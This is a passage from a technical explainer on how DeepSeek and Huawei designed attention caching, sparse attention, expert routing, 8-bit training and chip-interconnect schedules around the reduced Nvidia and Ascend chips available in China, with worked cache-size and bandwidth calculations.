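where *Kᵢ*ᵀ is the table *Kᵢ* with its rows and columns swapped. The model can therefore convert the query once and compare it directly with the stored *c* of every earlier token. It treats the values the same way, adding up the weighted *c* lists before multiplying the total by *Vᵢ*. After training, the tables no longer change, so engineers can merge *Kᵢ*ᵀ with the table that produces the query and save the extra step.

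This works only if nothing comes between the query and *Kᵢ*, but the usual way of representing word order puts a rotation there. DeepSeek's models, like most others, use rotary position embedding, which treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The product of a query and a key then reflects the distance between the two tokens. Because the rotation is different for every distance, engineers cannot merge the tables in advance, and the model would have to rebuild the keys.

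DeepSeek's solution was to keep position out of *c* entirely. The model computes a separate key *r* of 64 numbers from *h*, rotates it and shares it among all the heads. Each head's query gets an additional part *pᵢ* of the same length, also rotated. The score becomes

(*qᵢ* · *kᵢ* + *pᵢ* · *r*) ÷ √(128 + 64)

and the model turns the scores into weights as before. For each token and layer it now caches the 512 numbers of *c* and the 64 of *r*. That makes 576 numbers instead of 32,768, or 57 times fewer, and about the same as grouped-query attention would need with just over two groups. V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes per number, so its cache takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, as Zhao and colleagues report. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 9 gigabytes.

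In its V3 report, DeepSeek says it uses MLA for efficient inference and its form of mixture-of-experts for cheaper training. There, it claims only that MLA performs comparably to standard attention, whereas its V2 paper reported that MLA performed better. Wang and Kantarcioglu find the V2 result surprising because 512 numbers cannot carry as much information as the full keys and values. They suspect that the separate position key explains the improvement, but note that DeepSeek has not published a test of that part alone. Until someone runs one, the evidence better supports the V3 report's claim of comparable performance than the idea that compression itself improves a model.

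### What MLA asks of a chip

MLA saves memory but requires more arithmetic. When a V3 head works directly on the cached lists, it multiplies 576 numbers per earlier token to get the score and 512 to get the output, whereas a standard head multiplies 128 for each. This is about four times as much arithmetic on a cache 57 times smaller, so the chip does about 242 operations for each byte of cache it reads, compared with one in standard attention.

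MLA performs close to the 295 operations per byte read that an H800 can manage, so it makes good use of both the chip's processing power and its memory. It suits the H20 poorly, because that chip can do only about 37 operations per byte read. Going by peak speeds, an H20 would take more than five times as long as an H800 to work through the same V3 cache. The H20's advantage on long texts holds for models that spend most of their time reading memory, and MLA removes much of that reading.

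The H800 had the same memory as the H100, and no US rule yet restricted memory when DeepSeek published MLA, so MLA would have helped a developer with unrestricted H100s just as much per chip. But its smaller cache lets each chip serve more users at once, which matters more to a company that cannot easily buy additional chips.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA still compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total computation for attention. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues described this as a remaining problem for very long texts and mentioned sparse attention as one possible solution.

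DeepSeek adopted it the same year in V3.2, a successor to V3. DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small scoring network, the lightning indexer, which picks out the earlier tokens that are most likely to matter. The indexer has several heads of its own and a short key *b* for each earlier token. From the current token it computes a query *aₕ* and a weight *wₕ* for each of its heads *h*. An earlier token's score is

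score = Σ *wₕ* × max(0, *aₕ* · *b*)

If two heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their products with a token's key are 2 and −1, the negative product counts as zero, so the token's score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The model keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens and runs the main attention only on those, so its work stops growing once the text exceeds that number of tokens.

The model still has to keep every token in the cache, because one that is irrelevant now may be relevant later, and it also has to store the indexer's keys. The indexer still scores the whole text, and *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026), a paper from Peking University, points out that the overhead of such indexers increases with text length. The saving comes from using less computation for each comparison. In V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, scoring an entry takes about a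 sixteenth of the operations that full attention to it would take, and the indexer works with 4-bit numbers.

Leaving tokens out could damage a model, since a layer cannot use tokens its indexer has missed. However, Fu and colleagues note that a model using Native Sparse Attention, a related design that DeepSeek researchers helped develop, scored higher on average than a comparable model with full attention. The design's developers ran that comparison themselves, so it is encouraging but not independent evidence.

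### Compressing the text in V4

The V4 models accept texts of up to a million tokens. In its V4 report, DeepSeek gives two reasons for wanting such lengths. Reasoning models do better when they write long chains of intermediate steps, but the amount of computation ordinary attention requires limits how long those chains can be. Software agents also need very long inputs to carry out long tasks, as do analyses that span many documents.

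MLA had compressed the record of each token. V4 also merges the records of neighbouring tokens, using two kinds of attention in alternate layers.

Compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every four tokens. For each token, the model computes a list of 512 numbers and a set of weights. It then combines the lists:

compressed entry = Σ *wⱼ* × *eⱼ*

Here *eⱼ* is the list for token *j*, and *wⱼ* is its weight. The model computes a separate set of weights, adding up to one, for each of the 512 places in the list, so different tokens can dominate in different places. Each entry draws on eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, which makes the boundaries between groups less sharp. The indexer then scores the compressed entries, and V4-Pro attends to the 1,024 with the highest scores. A text of a million tokens has 250,000 entries, so a layer uses about 0.4 per cent of them for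 any one token.

Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them without an indexer. These layers cover the whole text in coarse form, while the other layers attend to selected parts in more detail.

In both kinds of layer, all heads share the same entries, as in multi-query attention, and use each entry as both key and value. A token cannot yet use the compressed group it belongs to, so every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek notes that recent tokens are also usually the most relevant.

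V4-Pro's cache takes up about 5 kilobytes per token. Each entry is 576 bytes, made up of 448 numbers that need one byte each and 64 numbers that carry position and need two bytes each. About 30 of the model's 61 layers store one entry and one 64-byte indexer key for every four tokens, which comes to 160 bytes per token in each layer. The heavily compressed layers add almost nothing. The total agrees with DeepSeek's own comparison, in which the cache is about 2 per cent of the size that a common form of grouped-query attention would need.

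DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's operations to produce a token and 10 per cent of its cache. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 per cent. V3.2's indexer scores a million tokens in every layer, while V4-Pro's scores 250,000 entries in about half of the layers. V4-Pro saves much less arithmetic on short texts, because most of the computation there comes from the active parameters, and V4-Pro uses more of them than V3.2.

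DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro for longer. It introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens, after a short stage to prepare the indexer.

The test results show no clear loss of quality, but they cannot rule one out. Before their final training as assistants, V4-Flash scored 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, compared with 40.2 for V3.2. V4-Flash uses only about a third as many active parameters as V3.2. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, V4-Flash scored 56.8 and V4-Pro 59.2, both below V3.2's 63.9. Neither result isolates the effect of attention, because DeepSeek also changed the training data, the training method and other parts of the architecture.

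In another test, a model must retrieve particular passages from a very long text. V4-Pro's results were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined visibly. At a million tokens, it scored 83.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. Compression may have contributed to the decline, but we can't tell how much without comparing V4-Pro to the same model using full attention. DeepSeek concedes that the architecture is rather complicated because its engineers kept many components that had worked in early tests to reduce risk. They plan to simplify it.

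### Sharing the cache between layers in V4.1-Flash

The next model simplified the design and made the cache smaller again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that sparse attention had already greatly reduced the computation needed for long texts, so storing and moving the cache had become the more pressing problem. Agents make this worse because they read far more than they write, with each use of a tool adding new material to the text, and they return to the same text repeatedly. Their caches fill the chip's high-bandwidth memory, the server's disks and the connections between them. DeepSeek calls this, together with the computation needed to process the input, the main obstacle to lowering its serving costs further. US rules had restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China for well over a year by then, but DeepSeek's stated reason is the cost of serving agents.

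V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, which DeepSeek divides into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each. In a normal transformer, every layer computes keys and values from its own input. Here, the decoder's keys and values for the long-range cache come from the output of the encoder's last layer. The model can therefore read nearly all of a user's text with just the first 20 layers, using 8 billion active parameters per token. Generating text takes all 40 layers and 16 billion active parameters per token. DeepSeek credits the idea to YOCO, an earlier design in which the upper half of a model reuses the cache of the lower half.

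Most layers also don't store a cache of their own. DeepSeek assigns each of them to one of three modes, apart from the first two, which use only the latest 128 tokens:

- A layer in full mode computes its own cache entries and runs the indexer to choose among them.
- A layer in reindex mode uses the entries of an earlier layer but makes its own selection.
- A layer in reuse mode takes over both the entries and the selection.

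In every mode, each layer computes its own queries and keeps its own record of the latest 128 tokens, so layers that share entries can produce different results. Only four of the 40 layers are in full mode, three in the encoder and one in the decoder. The encoder merges two tokens into each entry, while the decoder does not merge tokens. V4.1-Flash therefore compresses neighbouring tokens less than V4 did and saves memory by sharing entries between layers.

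DeepSeek also reduced the computation its indexers need. In V4-Pro, at a million tokens, scoring the compressed entries takes more than ten times as many operations as the attention that follows in the same layer. In V4.1-Flash's decoder, one layer scores the whole text and picks up to 2,048 blocks of eight positions. The later indexers search only these candidates, up to 16,384 positions, and each chooses 512 of them. As a result, lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

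Finally, DeepSeek stores most of each entry as 4-bit numbers. An entry has 512 of them, or 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors that preserve accuracy. The indexer's key adds 68 bytes, for a total of 356. The three encoder layers each store half an entry per token and the decoder layer stores a whole one, so each token takes 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes.

| Model | Main method | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
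|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | grouped-query attention | 389 KB | 49.8 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | multi-head latent attention | 70 KB | 9.0 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | merging neighbouring tokens | about 5 KB | about 0.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | sharing between layers | 890 bytes | 0.11 GB |

The figures for the last two models exclude the latest 128 tokens, which every layer stores separately. In V4.1-Flash, these tokens take up roughly 3 megabytes per conversation, regardless of its length.

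DeepSeek puts the total reduction in memory per token since its first model at 437 times. The architecture accounts for a factor of about 122, since V4.1-Flash stores about 1,600 numbers per token and the 67B model stored 194,560. The remaining factor of about 3.6 comes from using fewer bits per number, which engineers could also have done with the older designs, at some risk to accuracy.

The savings in off-chip storage come partly from an approximation. DeepSeek keeps caches on disk for at least 72 hours so that a returning user or agent does not have to wait while the model reprocesses everything. In V4, the uncompressed records of recent tokens took up nearly half of this space. V4.1-Flash instead keeps these records in the servers' ordinary memory for a few minutes. If they are gone when a user returns, the model approximates them by reprocessing the last 128 tokens. An exact reconstruction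 would require 128 tokens for every layer involved, because each layer's record depends on the one below. With this approximation, V4.1-Flash's stored cache is about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's.

DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from the 4-bit cache and a negligible one from the shortcut. It also describes V4.1-Flash, before its final training, as "fully on par" with its predecessors. But on LongBench-V2, which tests models on long texts, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, just above V4-Flash's 44.7 and well below V4-Pro's 51.5, even though it has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash and was trained on far more text. It did much better on other tests, such as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, where it scored 74.1 to V4-Pro's 73.5. The weak LongBench-V2 result may be due to the model's small number of active parameters, but long texts are also where a smaller cache would be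 most likely to affect performance.

All these figures come from DeepSeek's own tests. The company says it found no systematic decline in the cases it tried, but warns that the model could perform worse in untested situations if the indexer chooses the wrong entries or the reconstruction of recent tokens is inexact.

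## Training on the reduced chips sold to China

A model needs its KV cache only when it generates text, because in training it processes all the tokens of a text at once. The H800's weak point in training was its links to other chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server, and these chips had to exchange data constantly because each layer of the model had many small experts.

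Inside a server, the chips communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips. The H800's 400 gigabytes per second, like the H100's 900, counts both directions, so an H800 can send 200 while it receives 200. Zhao and colleagues put the achievable speed at about 160 each way. Servers are connected by InfiniBand, a type of data-centre network, and each of a server's eight chips has its own adapter that carries 50 gigabytes per second each way. Nvidia's H100 servers also have eight adapters of this speed, so the H800 was at a disadvantage only inside the server. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the adapters as compensation for the slower NVLink.

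The clearest consequence was that DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism. This common method splits each large multiplication among several chips, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues say it was inefficient over the H800's limited NVLink. Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold more data, so the engineers saved memory in other ways. For example, the training program discards the keys and values that MLA rebuilds, then recomputes them when needed. Leaving out tensor parallelism was a software decision, and DeepSeek could have used it to train the same model on other chips.

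### At most four servers per token

Most layers of V3 have 256 experts and one shared expert, and the router picks eight of the 256 for each token. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over eight servers, 32 to a server. If a token's eight experts were all in different servers, the chip would have to send eight copies of the token's data over InfiniBand. DeepSeek limited this to four by adding a step to the router:

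1. The router scores all 256 experts, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For each server, it adds up the two highest scores among the 32 experts there.
3. It keeps the four servers with the highest sums.
4. It picks the eight highest-scoring experts from the 128 in those servers.

Suppose three of a token's servers have already been chosen and two candidates remain for the last place. The top two experts score 0.9 and 0.1 on the first server, and 0.6 and 0.5 on the second. The second server is chosen because its total is higher, 1.1 to 1.0, so the token never reaches the expert that scored 0.9.

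The sending chip transmits one copy of the token to each of the four servers. There, the receiving chip forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold the chosen experts. At 160 gigabytes per second, NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so it can pass a token on to an average of 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one copy. DeepSeek calculates that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token, about 3.2 on each of the four servers, without spending more time on communication.

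This limit changes the architecture because it determines which experts can process a token. The model's parameters adapt to the limit during training, and anyone who runs the finished model has to apply it too. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek tested how such changes affected accuracy, first on small models, but they give a figure only for FP8.

However, the limit is poorly suited to the H800's restriction. It reduces traffic over InfiniBand, which was as fast as in an H100 server, and increases traffic over NVLink, which was slower. The method would work even better on H100s, where NVLink is nominally nine times as fast as InfiniBand, compared with four times on the H800.

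### Moving data during computation

Even with this limit, V3's transfers between servers took about as long as its computation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek designed a schedule called DualPipe to do both at once.

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 consecutive groups and placed each group on different chips. Each batch of training text passes through the groups in small portions. A forward pass takes a portion through the layers to produce predictions, and a backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first to work out how to change the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts layer, each pass alternates between computing (attention and the experts) and communicating (sending tokens to the experts and returning the results). DualPipe pairs one portion's forward pass with another's backward pass, so that a chip computes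 for one while its links carry data for the other.

A second problem is that chips at the end of such a pipeline sit idle until the first portion reaches them. DualPipe reduces this idle time by feeding in portions from both ends. Leaving communication aside, suppose a forward pass takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, half of it to compute the changes to the parameters. By DeepSeek's formulas, the standard schedule then leaves a chip idle for 45 units per batch, and DualPipe for 14. An earlier method, ZB1P, already reduces this to 15, so DualPipe's main advantage is that it overlaps transfers with computation. However, it requires the chips to store two copies of the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues report that a training step took 19.9 seconds, of which about 14 went to the paired forward and backward passes and 2 to gaps in the pipeline.

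Moving data also takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, or 15 per cent, for communication. These units forwarded data from InfiniBand to NVLink, copied it between areas of memory, added up the experts' results and converted number formats, while their circuits for multiplying matrices were almost unused. DeepSeek wrote some of the communication code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, so that the transfers would interfere less with the computation. It also urged chip makers to move this work to separate hardware.

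Both DualPipe and the reserved units are purely software. Without them, DeepSeek would have obtained the same model more slowly.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

To speed up the arithmetic, DeepSeek used FP8, an 8-bit number format, for most of the multiplication in V3's training. Nvidia's software had supported the format for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no earlier open-weight large model had used it.

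FP8 is very coarse. In the version DeepSeek used, one bit holds the sign, four set the scale and three hold the digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only the even numbers. The largest possible value is 448, so the program first divides each set of numbers by a scaling factor to make them fit. If one number is far larger than the rest, this division pushes the others towards zero, where many become indistinguishable. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scaling factor for every 128 of the numbers that represent a token, and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters, so that an outlier affects only its own group.

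Errors also build up when the chip adds thousands of products together. The H800's matrix circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In one of DeepSeek's tests, with 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's program therefore transfers the total to a more precise 32-bit format after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept attention, the router and the main copy of the parameters at higher precision. In trials with models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

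Training in FP8 does not change a model's architecture, including its layers and routing. The H100 has the same 8-bit speed as the H800 and the same limited precision when adding 8-bit products, so FP8 training is not specific to the H800.

DeepSeek reduces traffic by sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, although the results return as 16-bit numbers to preserve accuracy. It tried its own more accurate 8-bit format, LogFMT, but dropped it because converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100 per cent to the communication overhead.

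FP8 makes slow links more of a problem. It doubles the speed of the arithmetic but only reduces the traffic from four bytes to three for each number sent to an expert and back, so the links would have to be 1.5 times as fast to keep up. FP8 is therefore a good way to get more out of a limited number of chips but a poor way to compensate for slow links.

### Eight separate networks

DeepSeek connected its servers through eight separate InfiniBand networks, one for each chip position in a server, so all the chips in the first position share one network. To send data to a chip on a different network, a chip first passes it over NVLink to the neighbour in its own server that is on that network.

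This allows a large cluster with fewer switches. Each switch has 64 ports. If each lower switch connects to 32 chips and 32 upper switches, and each upper switch connects to 64 lower ones, a two-layer network can serve 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips. Eight such networks can serve 16,384. A conventional single network of that size would need a third layer, which Zhao and colleagues estimate would raise the cost per chip from about $4,400 to $7,500.

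DeepSeek never built the cluster at that size. Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over two thousand chips "due to policy and regulatory constraints", which suggests that regulation limited the number of chips as well as their speed. They do not say which policies. They estimate that a single two-layer network for 2,048 chips would have cost the same per chip. Training speed was also the same with a conventional layout, at about 273 billion tokens a day. The layout determines how the chips are wired together and has no effect on the model.

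### What the 5.576 million dollars covers

DeepSeek reports that V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours to train. The main training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and its final training as an assistant took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

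DeepSeek points out that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, training data and the actual cost of buying the cluster. In the last stage of its training, V3 learned partly from the output of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the figure excludes the cost of training that model too. The figure can be compared with another developer's cost for one final training run but not with a company's research budget, and it does not show how many chips DeepSeek owned.

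The number of hours is consistent with DeepSeek's other figures. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the main run. Dividing that by 2.664 million hours gives about 386 trillion operations per second for each chip, close to the 385 trillion they report from a separate measurement of training speed. Even with all this engineering, the chips ran at only 39 per cent of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers, and about 20 per cent of its top speed with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the work. The agreement makes an arithmetical error or a careless exaggeration unlikely, but it is not independent confirmation, because all the figures come from DeepSeek.

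### How fast the links need to be

In its V4 report, DeepSeek gives a formula for when computation can hide communication completely:

*C* ÷ *B* ≤ operations per token and expert ÷ bytes per token and expert

*C* is the number of operations the chip can do per second, and *B* is its interconnect bandwidth. *h* is the length of the list that represents a token, and *d* is the length of an expert's hidden layer. Each V4 expert has three tables of *h* × *d* parameters, one more than the simple kind described earlier. Each parameter takes two operations, so an expert does 6*hd* operations per token. Sending the token takes *h* bytes and returning the result takes 2*h*, for a total of 3*h*. The ratio of operations to bytes is therefore 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d*. In V4-Pro, *d* is 3,072, so the chip can do at most 6,144 operations in the time its links take to move one byte.

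DeepSeek does not specify whether the bandwidth *B* counts one direction or both, but one direction is the consistent choice. Each chip sends its own tokens to experts on other chips and returns results for the tokens it receives, so if the work is evenly spread, it sends 3*h* bytes and receives another 3*h* for each token an expert processes. Zhao and colleagues also divide the same 3*h* bytes by one-way bandwidth when they estimate how fast V3 could generate text.

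The table applies the formula to 8-bit arithmetic, at which the H100 and H800 both peak at about 1,978 trillion operations per second.

| Connection | One-way bandwidth | Operations per byte | Within 6,144? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, inside a server | 450 GB/s | about 4,400 | yes |
| H800, inside a server | 200 GB/s | about 9,900 | no |
| H100 or H800, between servers | 50 GB/s | about 39,600 | no |

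The H100's figure is four times the 1,100 given earlier for fine-grained experts, because the earlier figure assumed 16-bit arithmetic and counted bandwidth in both directions. If we counted both directions here, the H800's figure would fall to about 4,900 operations per byte, and the H800 would pass.

V4-Pro needs about 322 gigabytes per second each way to hide its data transfers behind computation. Inside a server, the H100's NVLink is faster than that, but the H800's reduced NVLink is slower. Between servers, both chips have less than a sixth of the bandwidth needed, so a developer with H100s would also have had to economise on that traffic.

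The formula assumes that chips run at top speed, which they do not in practice. It also leaves out the computation for attention, which allows more time for transfers, and the savings from sending only one copy to each server. Under the formula, transfers between servers for V3, with its smaller experts, would take nearly ten times as long as the computation, but DeepSeek found that the two took about the same time. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing chips than for predicting the speed of a particular training run.

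The H20 stays within the limit because its arithmetic is slow enough for an ordinary network to keep up. It can do only about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which with the same InfiniBand adapter works out to about 5,900 operations per byte sent between servers.

### V4 without the four-server limit

In V4, DeepSeek removed the limit on how many servers a token could be sent to, so a token can go to any experts. DeepSeek says it redesigned how it divides work among chips to keep training efficient. New software also overlaps communication and computation more closely by processing experts in small groups called waves. The chip starts computing as soon as one wave's tokens arrive, while the next wave's tokens are on their way and earlier results are returning. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with software that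 performs these steps separately.

DeepSeek also changed the experts in V4-Pro, which uses six per token instead of V3's eight. Their hidden layers are 50 per cent wider, so each expert does more arithmetic for every byte it receives. But the six experts can be on six different servers, while V3 used at most four. Traffic between servers can therefore be up to 50 per cent higher than in V3, while the arithmetic in the chosen experts is only 12.5 per cent higher. DeepSeek relies on better scheduling to handle the extra traffic.

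Of these adaptations, only the four-server limit changed V3's architecture. DeepSeek dropped the limit in its next major design but kept the small experts, which reduce the arithmetic needed on any chip. This suggests that features designed around a particular chip's links are easy to abandon when the software or hardware changes. But this is only one case, and DeepSeek does not explain whether it removed the limit because it had faster links, because the new software made the limit unnecessary, or because the limit had made the model worse.

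### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and the H20

Developers who trained on the H20 had full-speed links but were short of processing power. In November 2024, the Chinese internet company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that Tencent trained it on H20s and that efficient software had therefore defeated the controls.

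Gupta and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for evidence of the training hardware in the code Tencent published with the model. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a method of direct data transfer that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. Together, these features rule out AMD's chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards. The researchers acknowledge that the code does not show whether Tencent used the H20 rather than the A100, H100 or H800.

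The case for the H20 therefore depends on the README, the introductory file that accompanies the code. Gupta and colleagues report that it names the H20 as the chip Tencent used for training. But "training" in such a file can mean fine-tuning, the much smaller job of adapting a finished model. The README for *Hy3-preview*, a later Tencent model, has a "Model Training" section that lists hardware requirements for fine-tuning, starting at a single machine with eight chips. If the Hunyuan-Large README uses "training" in the same sense, it shows only that Tencent fine-tuned the model on H20s. The published training script may also be meant for users who want to adapt the model.

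Tencent had other chips it could have used. Gupta and colleagues found that it ran experiments for an image model on A100s, and that the team behind a Tencent video-game model later reported using eight H100s. Tencent probably used H20s at some point in its work on Hunyuan-Large, but the evidence does not show that it trained the model on them from the start.

Training Hunyuan-Large on H20s would have been possible but slow. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, a model with 52 billion active parameters would need about 1.5 million H20 hours for every trillion tokens, compared with about 220,000 H800 hours. Gupta and colleagues underestimate this difference because they credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, when its processing power is only about 15 per cent as high. The methods they highlight, such as mixture-of-experts, 16-bit training and splitting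 a model across chips, were also common among developers who had H100s. Even if Tencent did train the model on H20s, its use of these methods would not show that the chip had influenced the design.

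## Designing models for Chinese-made chips

Nvidia's reduced chips run the same software as its full versions, so a developer that moves from the H800 to the H20 can keep most of its code. Huawei's Ascend chips need different programming tools and differ in their balance of computing power, memory and connections between chips. Huawei has designed model architectures to suit these chips, while DeepSeek has mainly rewritten the software beneath its models so that they run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek now uses Ascend chips to serve its models to users on a large scale, but no public evidence confirms that it has trained a large model on them from scratch.

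### The Ascend 950

Huawei's current generation of AI chips comes in two versions that share a processor. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 1.6 terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Huawei intends it for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT, meant for generating text and for training, has more memory and reads it much faster.

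| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 74 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 1,030 trillion | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | about 260 |
| H100 | 1,978 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 590 |
| GB200, per processor | about 5,000 trillion | 186 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | about 625 |

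RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) reports the 950DT's memory and link figures, which come from plans Huawei published in 2025. The chip's processing speed comes from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. The GB200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's.

On paper, the 950DT is about half as fast at arithmetic as an H100 and a fifth as fast as a GB200 processor, but its links are faster than either's. It can do about 1,000 operations in the time its links take to send one byte. That is far below the limit of 6,144 that DeepSeek calculated for V4-Pro, so data transfers should not slow the chip down when it runs a mixture-of-experts model. Training depends more on arithmetic, so a developer would need many more of these chips than of Nvidia's.

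Huawei compensates for weak individual chips with supernodes, which are large groups of chips joined by fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 uses 384 Ascend 910C chips, the previous type. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Huawei said this machine had more processing power, memory and bandwidth than Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system, though it used much more electricity. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 42 of these machines would draw about 23 megawatts, or roughly 550 kilowatts each.

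Critics of the older Ascend chips complained of instability, slow connections between chips and poor software. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, has far fewer users than Nvidia's CUDA, which has been in use for many years and comes with libraries for most common tasks. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, conceded in 2025 that the company still trailed Nvidia in individual chips and in the software and products around them.

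### Pangu's grouped experts

In one of its Pangu language models, Huawei changed the architecture itself to suit Ascend. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), a paper by the company's Pangu team, starts from the problem that a router can send more work to some chips than to others. DeepSeek's method of adjusting a bias for each expert evens out the load over many batches, but a single small batch can still be uneven. Huawei measures this with a score:

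imbalance = (work on the busiest chip − work on the least busy chip) ÷ number of tokens in the batch

Work here means the number of times a chip runs an expert on a token. Suppose 16 tokens each use eight experts, and the experts are spread over eight chips. If the busiest chip handles 22 of the 128 computations and the least busy handles 10, the score is 0.75, and the other seven chips wait for the busiest to finish. Huawei simulated this case with 64 experts, choosing each token's eight at random, and the work was uneven in almost every batch.

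To balance the load across chips, Huawei divides the 64 experts into eight groups of eight and puts each group on its own chip or set of chips. For each token, the router scores all the experts and picks the best one in each group, so every group always has the same load. The model also has four shared experts.

Grouping sometimes prevents a token from using an expert it would otherwise have used. Suppose four experts have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, with the first two in one group and the last two in another. An ordinary router that picks two experts would choose the first and second, while a grouped router has to choose the first and third. With 64 experts, grouping reduces the number of possible combinations from about 4.4 billion to 8⁸, or about 17 million. Grouping also does not reduce traffic, because it sends every token to every group. DeepSeek's four-server limit in V3 did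 reduce traffic, but it did not guarantee an even load.

Huawei used simulation to choose the model's other dimensions to suit its Ascend chips. It compared candidates with 60 to 80 billion parameters that differed in the number of layers, attention heads and experts, and in how many numbers represent each token. The simulator used the processing speed, memory and links of two Ascend products to estimate how fast each candidate would run on them, and Huawei built the one with the best results.

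The finished model has 72 billion parameters, of which about 16.5 billion are active. Huawei says it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's 16-bit speed. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or two-fifths of what V3 needed.

On a newer Ascend server, the model generates 1,148 tokens per second per card, which Huawei says is faster than comparable dense models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Huawei also reports better test results than Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and other open models. But Qwen3-32B is dense, so a comparison with it can't separate the benefit of grouping from that of mixture-of-experts in general. The training measurements are more informative. Grouping reduced the largest difference in running time between chips by more than half, but didn't remove it, probably because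 chips with the same number of tokens can still take different amounts of time.

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that the model's parameters were suspiciously similar to those of an older Qwen model, which would mean that Huawei had not trained its model from scratch. Huawei denied this. If the claim is true, the model is weaker evidence about training on Ascend, but this would not change how grouping works.

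### DeepSeek's number format

DeepSeek took its first public step towards Chinese chips in August 2025, when it released V3.1 and said the model used UE8M0 FP8, a number format designed for upcoming Chinese chips. Chinese chip shares rose on the news.

UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factors that make 8-bit training possible. It uses all eight bits for an exponent, so each factor must be a power of two. A factor of 3, for example, becomes 4. This loses a little precision, but each factor takes one byte instead of four, and the chip can apply it by changing an exponent instead of multiplying.

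A group of companies including Nvidia and AMD had published the same format in 2023 as part of an industry standard, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the Ascend 950DT supports MXFP8, the standard's 8-bit format. DeepSeek therefore prepared its models for Chinese chips without making them dependent on those chips. Like 8-bit training in general, the format does not change a model's architecture.

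### Software for both makes

Every operation in a model runs as a kernel, a small program usually written for one type of chip. V4's architecture would have needed hundreds of separate operations, and DeepSeek replaced most of them with combined kernels written in TileLang, an open-source language. A programmer describes the calculation in TileLang, and a compiler translates it for a particular chip. DeepSeek also used TileLang to try out variants of attention quickly.

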